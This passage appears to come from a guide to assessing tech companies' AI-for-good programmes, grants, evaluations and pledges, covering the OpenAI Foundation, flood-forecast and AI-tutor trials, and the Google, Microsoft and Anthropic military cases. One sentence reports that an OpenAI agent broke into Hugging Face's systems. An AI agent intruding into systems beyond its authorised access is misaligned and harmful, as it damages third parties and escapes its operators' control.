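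One of them, the Three Rivers Young Peoples Orchestras in Pittsburgh, received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget. It proposed to look into an app that would record rehearsals and match the conductor's comments to the right passages of music. The cash came without conditions, which is generous for an organisation of that size, because the orchestra can spend the money on something else if the app turns out to be a poor idea.

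The Foundation's larger promises are harder to track. In October 2025, it committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for limiting the harms of AI, but set no timetable. The following March, its chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. That wording is weaker than a promise, although the Foundation later called the $1 billion a commitment.

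The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网) reported in *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026) that, by early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. So the Foundation has met its target early if "invest" means approve, but probably not yet if it means pay. Funders usually pay research grants in instalments, so the gap isn't suspicious in itself. Even the amount paid out is far more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*.

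The $1 billion is 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. That is a fairer comparison than OpenAI's revenue, because the Foundation gives from its own assets. As a share of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts at about $50 billion in a linked headline, it is about 2%. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply. It also holds almost all its wealth in one company and can't spend shares until it turns them into cash. Still, at $1 billion a year, it would take at least 25 years to fulfil the $25 billion commitment, and longer if some of the money went to other causes.

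Adding up the Foundation's announcements would count some of the money two or three times.

| Announced | Sum and purpose | Overlap with larger sums |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion for health research and AI resilience | None |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion within a year | Part of it counts towards the $25 billion |
| April 2026 | More than $100 million for Alzheimer's research | Probably within both |
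| By June 2026 | $50 million for a second People-First AI Fund | Within the $1 billion |
| August 2026 | $100 million to the Common Health Coalition | Probably within the $1 billion |
| October 2026 | $50 million for city services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | Unclear, as is each foundation's share |

The last four rows add up to about $300 million, so outsiders would need a list of the other grants to account for the full $1 billion. The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 became public only in December 2026. If the next one takes as long, the figures for 2026 will appear in late 2027. Until then, an assessor can ask recipients what they have received, since many universities and charities publish their own accounts.

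Assessors can also follow each programme by name. In the March update, Taylor listed jobs and economic impact as one of four areas for the $1 billion and promised "substantial resources" for it. The OpenAI Foundation's website now lists three priority programmes, and jobs isn't among them. The work may be continuing under another heading, but an assessor should ask which grants it has produced.

### Terms that change what a grant is worth

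The OpenAI Foundation's programmes differ considerably in how much freedom they give partners. In October 2026, the Foundation awarded the second $50 million of the People-First AI Fund to 163 nonprofits. The Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the fund as "product-agnostic", meaning that recipients may use any company's AI tools, or none, so the grants are not tied to OpenAI's products.

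The programme with the Rockefeller Foundation, Cities Deliver, has tighter conditions. Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026) explains that organisations working with a city can apply for between $500,000 and $2 million, but may not use the money to buy equipment or to pay the city directly. Because the grant goes entirely to its partner, a city could be left running a tool for years after the grant ends, so it should agree in advance who will pay for upkeep. Nonprofit Brief also notes that the programme's formal terms override its published answers to questions, and that the signed grant agreement overrides both. The announcement has less authority than any of these, so an assessor should not rely on it alone.

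The table applies the six questions to one example of each model.

| What to establish | Microsoft's damage map | Washington state credits | People-First AI Fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner gets | Staff time and computing | Azure credits and scientists' help | Unrestricted cash |
| How long it lasts | One disaster | Ask when unused credits expire | Ask whether the grant is renewable |
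| Who chose the problem | The Red Cross needed the map | Applicants proposed, Microsoft selected | The Foundation set three themes, and recipients choose the work |
| Who owns data and code | Ask separately about images, labels, model and map | Ask before uploading any data | Probably the recipient, but check the agreement |
| Who maintains the tool | Someone must train a new model each time | Probably the recipient, at full price | The recipient |
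| Tie to the donor | Reliance on the lab's staff | Strong, because credits only work on Azure | None to a particular product |

### What industry bodies ask of their members

An assessor needs to ask different questions about industry bodies, because they ask something of their members instead of giving to partners. These questions are what members must do, who checks, and what happens to members that don't comply.

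The Partnership on AI has more than 100 members and mostly publishes voluntary guidance for them. It made one of its more definite demands of organisations that signed up to its 2023 framework on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. These organisations, including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC, agreed to write case studies on how they applied the framework, but no one set a standard they had to meet.

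Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020. It said it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. This is one former member's judgement, but Access Now had taken part for more than a year. Its resignation also shows the limits of a critic's influence inside such a body, since the companies remained members after it left.

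The Frontier Model Forum is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. At the launch, the founders said that members must develop frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. Companies that meet these criteria can still differ widely. SaferAI, for example, found large differences between members' written safety frameworks. In 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities.

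Neither body is known to have expelled a company over its safety practices, and neither publishes regular audits of its members. However, companies might tell each other less about a newly discovered weakness if admitting it could lead to expulsion. The information-sharing agreement may well be the most valuable thing the Forum has produced, but outsiders can't see what members share, so they can learn little about a company's behaviour from its membership alone.

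The Forum's AI Safety Fund is easier to assess because it spends money. The founding members and several philanthropists announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent safety research. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and members have no duty to act on what the researchers find. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025, and then the Forum took over. Because the Forum is the companies' own association, anyone relying on the research has reason to ask who selects the projects.

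### Who benefits from the arrangement

The main argument for these programmes is that they bring scarce skills to groups that couldn't afford to hire specialists or wouldn't need them often enough. The Pittsburgh orchestra has an annual budget of about $900,000, and one experienced AI engineer could cost a large part of that. Even the Red Cross would have little reason to employ a team that can train a new damage model in two hours, because it would need the team only occasionally. A company that already employs such people can lend them to many organisations in turn.

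Corporate money can also pay for work that markets neglect. In *AI for Alzheimer's*, which explains the Foundation's research grants, Trefethen says the Foundation will fund tests of treatments that are no longer under patent, such as a shingles vaccine that might protect against Alzheimer's. A drug company has little incentive to pay for such a trial, because its competitors could sell the same product. The Foundation also plans to fund datasets that any researcher can use.

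Critics object that the companies choose the problems, and tend to choose those that suit their technology. The Foundation's own reasoning partly supports this objection. Trefethen says the Foundation chose Alzheimer's partly because of the suffering it causes, but also because its complexity is "a good fit for AI", and calls it a clear test of what AI can do for human health. This is a sensible way to decide where AI might help, but it doesn't establish which health problem most needs $100 million.

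In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, Makanju announced $100 million for the Common Health Coalition, which aims first to double hepatitis C cure rates in four US states. Doctors have had a highly effective cure for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated because of problems with access, diagnosis and follow-up. AI tools may well help clinics find patients who have dropped out of care, but hiring more nurses might also do this, perhaps for less money. The people running a programme set up to use AI are unlikely to compare the two, so an assessor should ask whether the partners could spend the money on nurses if the tools worked less well than hoped.

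A second criticism is that the donors gain customers. This clearly applies to credits, because people who use them learn one company's products. It applies less to unrestricted cash, but the OpenAI Foundation still benefits if AI spreads, because almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. A few hundred small charities could hardly affect the value of those shares, but city governments and health departments are bigger customers. Cities Deliver calls for "frontier AI solutions", according to The Rockefeller Foundation's announcement, *Rockefeller Foundation, OpenAI Foundation Announce $50 Million Partnership*. OpenAI is one of the few companies that make frontier models, so it could benefit even if the programme never favours it.

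Donors also gain goodwill, sometimes when they need it. Fortune (2026) noted that the Foundation set out its $1 billion plan while communities worried about data centres raising electricity costs and families were suing over chatbots' effects on mental health. OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge came two months after one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The timing doesn't make the help less useful to a hospital that receives it. But goodwill becomes a problem when it discourages criticism, and part of some recipients' work is to criticise. OpenAI's money goes to local newsrooms that may need to report on data centres. It also goes to think tanks that advise governments on AI policy (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*).

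Outsiders can judge partners' influence on a programme partly by looking for decisions the partners changed. The OpenAI Foundation created the People-First AI Fund on the recommendation of an outside commission, whose members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta. According to Fortune, the commission also urged OpenAI to give its nonprofit much more money and to consult communities extensively about how AI affects them. The funding has increased a great deal, but the extent of the consultation is harder to judge because the Foundation describes the feedback only in general terms and its board still makes the final decisions on grants.

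## Judging whether a public-good project helped anyone

A charity can receive everything a company promised it and still help nobody. An accurate flood forecast, for example, may reach only people who can already see the river rising. To judge a project's benefit, an assessor has to trace how the software affected the people it is supposed to serve, then work out how they would have fared without it.

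### Five levels of evidence

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) separates four levels of evidence for AI tools: whether the system performs as intended, whether people take up the product and keep using it, whether it changes what they think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health, learning or income. Funders also need a fifth level of evidence, on whether the project does more good than the same money would have done elsewhere.

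| Question | What would show it for a flood-alert service | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model accurate? | Floods came where and when it predicted | Compare forecasts with river gauges or satellite images |
| Do people use it? | Households got the alert before the water came | Usage logs, checked against a household survey |
| Does a decision change? | Families moved food, animals or children who would otherwise have stayed | Compare behaviour with and without the alerts |
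| Do lives improve? | Less illness, debt or lost property | A randomised trial, or another comparison of similar people |
| Was it the best use of the money? | More harm avoided per dollar than by giving out boats or cash | Compare costs and results with the alternatives |

A good result at one level may not carry through to the next. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students could use the language model GPT-4 freely while practising. They solved more practice problems than other students but did worse on later exams taken without it. Judged only by use or practice scores, the tool would have looked like a success. The *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) from J-PAL, a research network at MIT that specialises in randomised trials, warns that data on engagement and technical performance alone cannot show that people's lives improved.

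A project may help far fewer people than it covers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company announces that its flood alerts cover one million people. If 20% of them see an alert in time, and 30% of those 200,000 act on it, 60,000 people act. If half of the 60,000 would have acted anyway, because a neighbour warned them or they were watching the river, the alerts changed what 30,000 people did. That is 3% of the number announced, and even those people benefited only if what they did protected them.

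If the service cost $600,000 (also invented), the company spent 60 cents per person covered but $20 per person helped. If a charity could help people equally well with loudspeakers for $15 per person, funding it would be a better use of the money. Getting alerts to 40% of people in time instead of 20% would double the number helped if nothing else changed, but extending coverage to another million people without phones might help almost nobody.

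### How a randomised trial works

The hardest number to find in that example is the share of people who would have acted anyway (half). Comparing people who use a flood app with people who don't won't reveal it, because users are probably richer and more cautious. Comparing the same people before and after doesn't work well either, because harvests, prices and the weather also change.

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the service. A computer might pick 150 of 300 villages, for example. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be similar on average in wealth, caution and everything else, including things nobody measured. If the villages with the service then do better by more than chance would easily explain, the service is probably the reason.

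Researchers usually compare everyone in the two groups, including people who were offered the tool but never used it. This "intent-to-treat" result is closest to what a government would get by offering the tool widely. Researchers often report it in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's results are. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

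Microsoft's AI for Good Lab has no single measure of benefit. Its director, Juan M. Lavista Ferres, said in an interview for Microsoft's *FYAI* series that the definition of impact "is unique to each project", but that the lab always considers whether people's lives have improved and by how much. Some variety is unavoidable because a project that counts giraffes and one that predicts malnutrition can't use the same measure, but an assessor can ask the same five questions about both. A lab that defines impact only after seeing the results can choose whichever level went well.

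The examples in the interview are mostly about what the lab's models can do. In Ethiopia, its flood model detected nearly three times as many flood-prone areas as existing datasets. In Kenya, the lab used the model to estimate that floods in May 2024 had affected or threatened 75,000 hectares of cropland. Lavista Ferres doesn't say what either government did differently as a result. The lab is also developing a way to detect an eye disease in premature babies from smartphone videos. To judge whether that project helps, outsiders would need to know how many babies keep their sight because someone treated them in time.

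Lavista Ferres started at Microsoft in 2009 running randomised experiments, so the lab's leadership knows the method. The lab could publish each project's measure, comparison and date of the final count before the work begins. Outsiders could then check the results, even if the lab kept a separate definition of success for each project.

### Google's flood forecasts

Google's claims about its flood forecasts mostly concern coverage. In its February 2026 progress report, Google described "forecasting floods for 700 million people". A month later, in its *Groundsource* announcement, Google said its river forecasts for the most significant floods covered 2 billion people in more than 150 countries. Coverage is unlikely to have nearly tripled in a month, so the two figures probably use different definitions or dates. Both count people who live where Google makes forecasts, whether or not a warning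 reached them.

Field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Bihar, a flood-prone state in northern India. Two economists, Maulik Jagnani of Tufts University and Rohini Pande of Yale, have been running it since 2021 with Google and a local charity, Yuganter. The trial covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each serve two to five villages. In all of them, Google sends an alert to Android phones when it predicts a flood. In 160 of them, picked at random, trained volunteers also spread the warning by loudspeaker, by telephone and door to door. The smartphone alerts alone were unlikely to be enough. According to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, only about one in five people in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages in Bihar used a smartphone.

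In the 2022 flood season, households with volunteers received an average of 2.37 more alerts than the others, an increase of 290%, which implies that households without volunteers averaged only about 0.8 alerts. For the next year, IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) gives a wider gap of 3.52 alerts, or 503%, which implies about 0.7 alerts per household without volunteers. Google's system covered these households throughout, yet many of them apparently received no alerts.

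The trial also found that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than inland households without them, according to J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*. J-PAL gives this result only for inland households, so an assessor should ask how other households behaved.

After the 2022 results, Jagnani and Pande wrote in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* that they still had to find out whether better warnings reduced people's asset losses and helped more of them survive.

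After the 2023 season, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed 5,582 households, about 79% of the intended sample, to measure some of these outcomes. Households with volunteers spent roughly 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries. IDinsight describes these as falls of 35.51% and 8.92%, but the percentages are probably shares of total medical spending, not of illness and injury spending separately, because both imply the same starting amount of about 19,400 rupees. Among the households worst hit by flooding, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on measures of economic well-being and were less likely to take out loans or mortgage their assets.

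The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households between $12.14 and $36.43 in medical costs in a severe flood season. The average return depends on how often such seasons occur. If one year in three were severe and the programme saved nothing in the others, the lower estimate would average about $4 saved per dollar spent, which would still be a very good return.

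These results are better evidence that the volunteers helped than that the forecasts did. Both groups had Google's phone alerts, so the trial can't isolate their effect, but the low numbers without volunteers suggest that alerts alone achieve little in places like rural Bihar. The volunteers needed a forecast to pass on, but one from another source might have worked as well.

The results are also early. Jagnani and Pande registered their plan for *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool* (2019) before the trial started, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing outcome. But some of the outcomes they named are broad, such as "post-flood socioeconomic indicators", so readers of the final paper should check that it doesn't report only the favourable ones.

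### Cash before a flood

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, used Google's flood forecasts to time payments of $105 in Kogi state, Nigeria. In *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025), it reports that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. All 53 communities it chose flooded, so it evidently picked the right places.

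The improvements in people's lives are much weaker evidence that the forecasts helped. GiveDirectly compared recipients with themselves at an earlier date and describes no comparison group. Recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood, which brought the total to $315. The median recipient's income was about $3 a week, so this was about two years' income, and it would presumably have helped these families whenever it arrived.

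The summary at the top of GiveDirectly's account also overstates how many people received money before the flood peaked. It puts the number at more than 4,600, but according to the details further down, it was 3,250. GiveDirectly paid another 1,400 people on 24 October, three days after the peak, because it had paused payments to check identities.

To find out what a forecast adds, researchers need to give two groups the same money at different times. The International Rescue Committee did this in north-east Nigeria, where it randomly assigned households to receive cash before or after a flood. Those paid early took more precautions, invested more in productive assets and relied less on harmful ways of coping. Google.org funded the work, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes*. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) describes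 a similar trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, which compared cash sent within days of a flood with the same amount sent months later. It found that the faster payments improved food security and well-being. Both trials support using forecasts to send money sooner, though neither shows that Google's forecasts are better for this than anyone else's.

### AI tutors

Researchers have tested AI tutors unusually well, and the results vary widely. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one of the most favourable results, from a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 mathematics classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks students questions instead of simply giving answers. In these classes, teachers introduced each lesson, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. The other classes had their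 usual lessons.

After eight weeks of use, the classes with Gemini were ahead by 0.258 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data well, ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate the average gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because students in those countries typically learn little in a year, about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations on this comparison.

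Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. At that rate, a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this problem plainly and say they want future versions to help weaker students most.

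Google DeepMind led the project, so the company was testing its own product. Other organisations handled parts of the work, which limits Google DeepMind's control over the result. Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation, and Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Google.org and the Gates Foundation supported the trial. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, but outsiders can't rerun it because the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trials, lists the data as unavailable for public use.

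Classes that used Gemini in the trial also got tablets or computers, structured work in pairs, and help from a monitor at each school who charged the devices and fixed technical faults. Any of these might have contributed to the results. Data collection ended within a week of the last lessons, so the trial doesn't show whether students remembered what they had learned.

Oreopoulos and Low found much smaller gains in a study of 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. They randomly assigned whole grades to use Khan Academy, a nonprofit's online practice programme, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included other software. Access to both Khan Academy and Khanmigo raised scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what Oreopoulos and Low would expect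 from Khan Academy without any AI.

Tennessee students made little use of Khanmigo. 96% tried it at least once, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. This may explain part of the difference from Sierra Leone, where teachers built whole lessons around the Gemini tutor and 69% of students in the Gemini classes used it for at least 12 hours. The help available without an AI tutor also differed, as Tennessee students without Khanmigo were already getting extra help in small groups, while qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone.

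In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder focuses on a larger gain from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the implied effect of participating actively for a full year. That figure is useful to a teacher who can make sure students take part. A school district deciding whether to buy the programme should expect a gain closer to 0.06 to 0.08, because some of its students will also leave the sessions or take little part.

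The Tennessee result looks better when cost is considered. The programme cost about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations but often costs several thousand dollars. With $3,000, a district might tutor one student or provide the software to 200. The 200 small gains would add up to far more learning, though a student who is badly behind may need the tutor. But this comparison attributes everything the package achieved to the AI. If Khan Academy does equally well without Khanmigo, the AI tutor may have added very little.

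Whether an AI tutor does harm can also depend on its design. Oreopoulos and Low report that, in the experiment with GPT-4, students who used a version restricted to tutoring-style guidance didn't suffer in later exams.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters and let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Students learned more, but their course activity and satisfaction didn't change, so a university that relied on activity logs and course evaluations would have missed the benefit.

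A company could cite the Sierra Leone trial as evidence that AI tutors work, and a critic could cite the Tennessee trial as evidence that they add little. An assessor should look for the trial that most resembles the project, especially in how much teachers direct the tool's use and what help students would get without it.

### When a trial costs too much

Many people who run these projects say randomised trials are too slow and expensive, but a large company can evidently run a useful one within a year. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* reports a growing concern that AI products change faster than researchers can test them. The Bihar trial supports this concern, since Jagnani and Pande registered it in 2019 and planned to run it until July 2026. But Google and Fab AI published their report about five months after the last lesson in Sierra Leone, and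 Google could replace the model partway through the trial, as it would for any other school.

Small projects have a better excuse for not running a randomised trial. Even with 48 classes, the Sierra Leone trial left a wide range of possible effects, so a charity with four classes would learn almost nothing from running the same trial. Other projects have nothing to randomise, as when Microsoft's lab mapped the damage from one tornado in one town, Rolling Fork.

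Running a trial too early is also a risk. In IDinsight's *Evaluating AI for social impact*, Temina Madon, co-founder of the Agency Fund, which supports global development organisations, says that many turn to trials before they understand how people experience their product. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders to match their demands to a product's stage of development and not to ask for impact evaluations too early. J-PAL and the Agency Fund both have ties to AI companies. J-PAL studies AI programmes with Google.org, and the Agency Fund has run an accelerator with OpenAI. Their advice still seems sensible, but a company could misuse it by claiming, years after releasing a product, that it is still too young to test.

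For a small project, the Center for Global Development describes a minimum for each level:

- **Accuracy:** 30 to 50 realistic test cases, expert review of the answers, and a pass mark set before release.
- **Use:** automatic records of how many people try the tool and how many come back.
- **Behaviour:** one measure of what people do, a short survey, an outside check and at least one early sign of harm.
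- **Outcomes:** a comparison group large enough to detect the effect, a record of which version people used, and the costs.

Small projects can often manage everything except the comparison group. They may not need their own if earlier trials have tested whether the kind of help they provide benefits the people who receive it. Since trials have found that early cash helps families in floods, a lab whose forecast triggers such payments mainly has to show that the forecast is accurate and the money arrives sooner than it otherwise would. This holds only if the families, the floods and the sums are reasonably similar to those in the trials.

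To check a damage map's accuracy, the Red Cross could inspect a random sample of buildings. It could also ask coordinators where they plan to send teams, show them the map, and record whether they change their minds. This would take a few hours of staff time during a response and would reveal much more than the number of maps the lab has made. A map that never changed a plan is very unlikely to have helped, though a changed plan wouldn't prove that the map saved anyone.

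Small organisations can afford some trials, but the results need careful reading. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes quick, practitioner-led trials of an AI tutor for GCSE science, a set of exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils assigned to the tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But 30.7% of the pupils who took the first test didn't take the last one, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the tutor group. The result overstates the benefit if the comparison group lost mostly strong pupils, and understates it if the group lost mostly weak ones.

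Funders can also build a comparison group into how they give. The first People-First AI Fund had far more applicants than grants, so many applicants near the cut-off were probably of similar quality. A fund could choose among such applicants by lottery and follow up with both winners and losers a year later. A company that plans to reach every district eventually could randomise the order and compare early districts with those still waiting.

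Labs that mainly produce datasets or research need a different test, because they may help people only through what others build. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening* (2025) argues that researchers who use machine learning for social good focus too much on deploying new systems and evaluate those deployments poorly. For a public dataset, an assessor can start by finding out who has used it and for what, then look for evidence on the most important uses.

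The amount of evidence to expect from a project depends on its size and on what its sponsor claims for it. Accuracy tests and user records are enough for a three-village project that its sponsor presents as a pilot. A company that says its tool serves hundreds of millions of people can afford to measure what happened to a few thousand of them.

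## Checking what the company did when a promise was costly

Trials and usage records can show whether a programme helps people, but not whether the company will keep its promises when doing so means losing money. To judge that, outsiders need to look at decisions where keeping a promise conflicted with the company's interests.

When keeping a promise is also profitable, outsiders learn little about whether the promise constrains the company. A company that sells a hiring tool would probably test it for bias without any promise, because its customers are afraid of lawsuits. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company takes its promises seriously. If serious companies keep a profitable promise 95% of the time and other companies keep it 90% of the time, seeing the company keep it raises the observer's estimate only to 51%. If serious companies keep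 a costly promise 70% of the time and others only 10%, seeing the company keep it raises the estimate from 50% to about 88%, and seeing the company break it lowers the estimate from 50% to 25%.

Checking a costly case takes four steps:

1. Find a decision in which keeping the promise would have cost the company something it wanted, such as a contract, an earlier launch or scarce chips. OpenAI's 20% computing pledge created a conflict of this kind.
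2. Date the promise and the decision, to check that the promise came first.
3. Work out what the company gave up, and compare it with what the company kept.
4. Ask whether pressure from staff, journalists, customers or governments explains the result. If they had already made breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it, the case mostly shows that pressure works.

### Google's weapons pledge

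The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, gives a dated history of Google's military work. In 2017 and 2018, Google worked on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. The contract was worth less than $10 million, but people inside Google saw it as a way into larger defence work. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest and at least a dozen resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

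Leaving Maven is poor evidence that the pledge constrained Google, because the company decided to leave before it published the pledge, and did so under pressure from its staff. A better test came that October, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion and cited its new principles. But Google also said that it lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, and many people expected Amazon to win, so Google may not have had a very good chance of winning the contract anyway.

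The pledge was also narrower than people tend to remember. Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. It later signed a $1.2 billion contract with Amazon to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military, and won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Neither deal clearly broke the pledge, since armed forces use cloud computing for payroll as well as for targeting. But the work that the pledge ruled out became more valuable as Google's defence business grew.

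On 4 February 2025, Google deleted the list. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune (2025). The education company DeepLearning.AI defended the change in *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work*, arguing that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that refusing to take part wouldn't remove the risks. It also noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had relaxed their own restrictions in 2024.

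Critics objected to the loss of a definite rule. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, described the change as a broken promise, and a letter from the Office of Senator Markey called Google's new language vague. Google did little to explain the deletion. When a reporter asked about it, a spokesperson pointed to the blog post by Hassabis and Manyika, which didn't mention the old promises. Their argument about democracies may justify defence work, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

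About 15 months later, on 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use their AI on classified networks. Around 600 Google employees had asked the chief executive in April not to deepen this work. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a director resigned over the contracts in June. Two researchers had left by October, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes).

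Google can fairly say that the world changed between 2018 and 2025, and it rewrote its rule openly before signing the classified deal. But staff protest and the size of the market explain its decisions at least as well as the pledge does. The pledge lasted less than seven years, and Google faced no penalty for deleting it.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company had reason to enforce this rule loosely against the Israeli Ministry of Defense, because the ministry bought its software, cloud storage and AI services.

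In February 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, and some Microsoft employees protested. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to help. That May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

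On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. His *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* said that the company had found evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including on the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

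The first review missed something important, and the blind spots Microsoft listed in May don't explain why. The recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud, not on the ministry's servers or a competitor's. In the second review, reviewers looked at Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages and, according to the company, never opened the customer's files. The first review could presumably have used many of the same records. The main difference seems to be that the second team knew which unit and which kind of data to look for. Smith thanked *The Guardian* and said some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

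When a company says its review "found no evidence" of a breach, an assessor therefore needs to know what the reviewers searched. A useful statement would list the customer accounts they examined, the records they opened and the allegations they tested. Microsoft's May statement included none of these details.

Smith justified the decision on principle, saying "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians." Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. Amnesty International pointed out that the company still supplied the ministry with other products. According to a Verge article republished by TechYes, No Azure for Apartheid, a group of protesting workers, said most of the contract remained intact and linked the decision to its sit-in at Smith's office less than a month earlier. The New Arab reported that around a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after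 protests.

Microsoft gave up some revenue from one unit and kept the rest of the relationship. The decision may also have had little effect on the surveillance. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the August report. Sources cited in an extract from *The Guardian*, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, say the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

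The written rule still mattered because, once journalists had supplied the evidence, Microsoft could cite a term its customer had accepted, and protesters could ask why the company wasn't enforcing it. The case suggests that Microsoft will enforce this promise, at least in part, when outsiders show publicly that a customer is breaking it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government pressured the company to abandon its limits, which makes the case more informative about the company's own commitment.

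Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to US defence agencies through the data company Palantir in 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, though Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to ThePrint's *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026). *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that Axios then reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the raid, and that Anthropic said it had only discussed its usage policy, including its "hard limits around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance". Anthropic had therefore stated these limits publicly by 19 February, before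 it had to choose whether to keep them.

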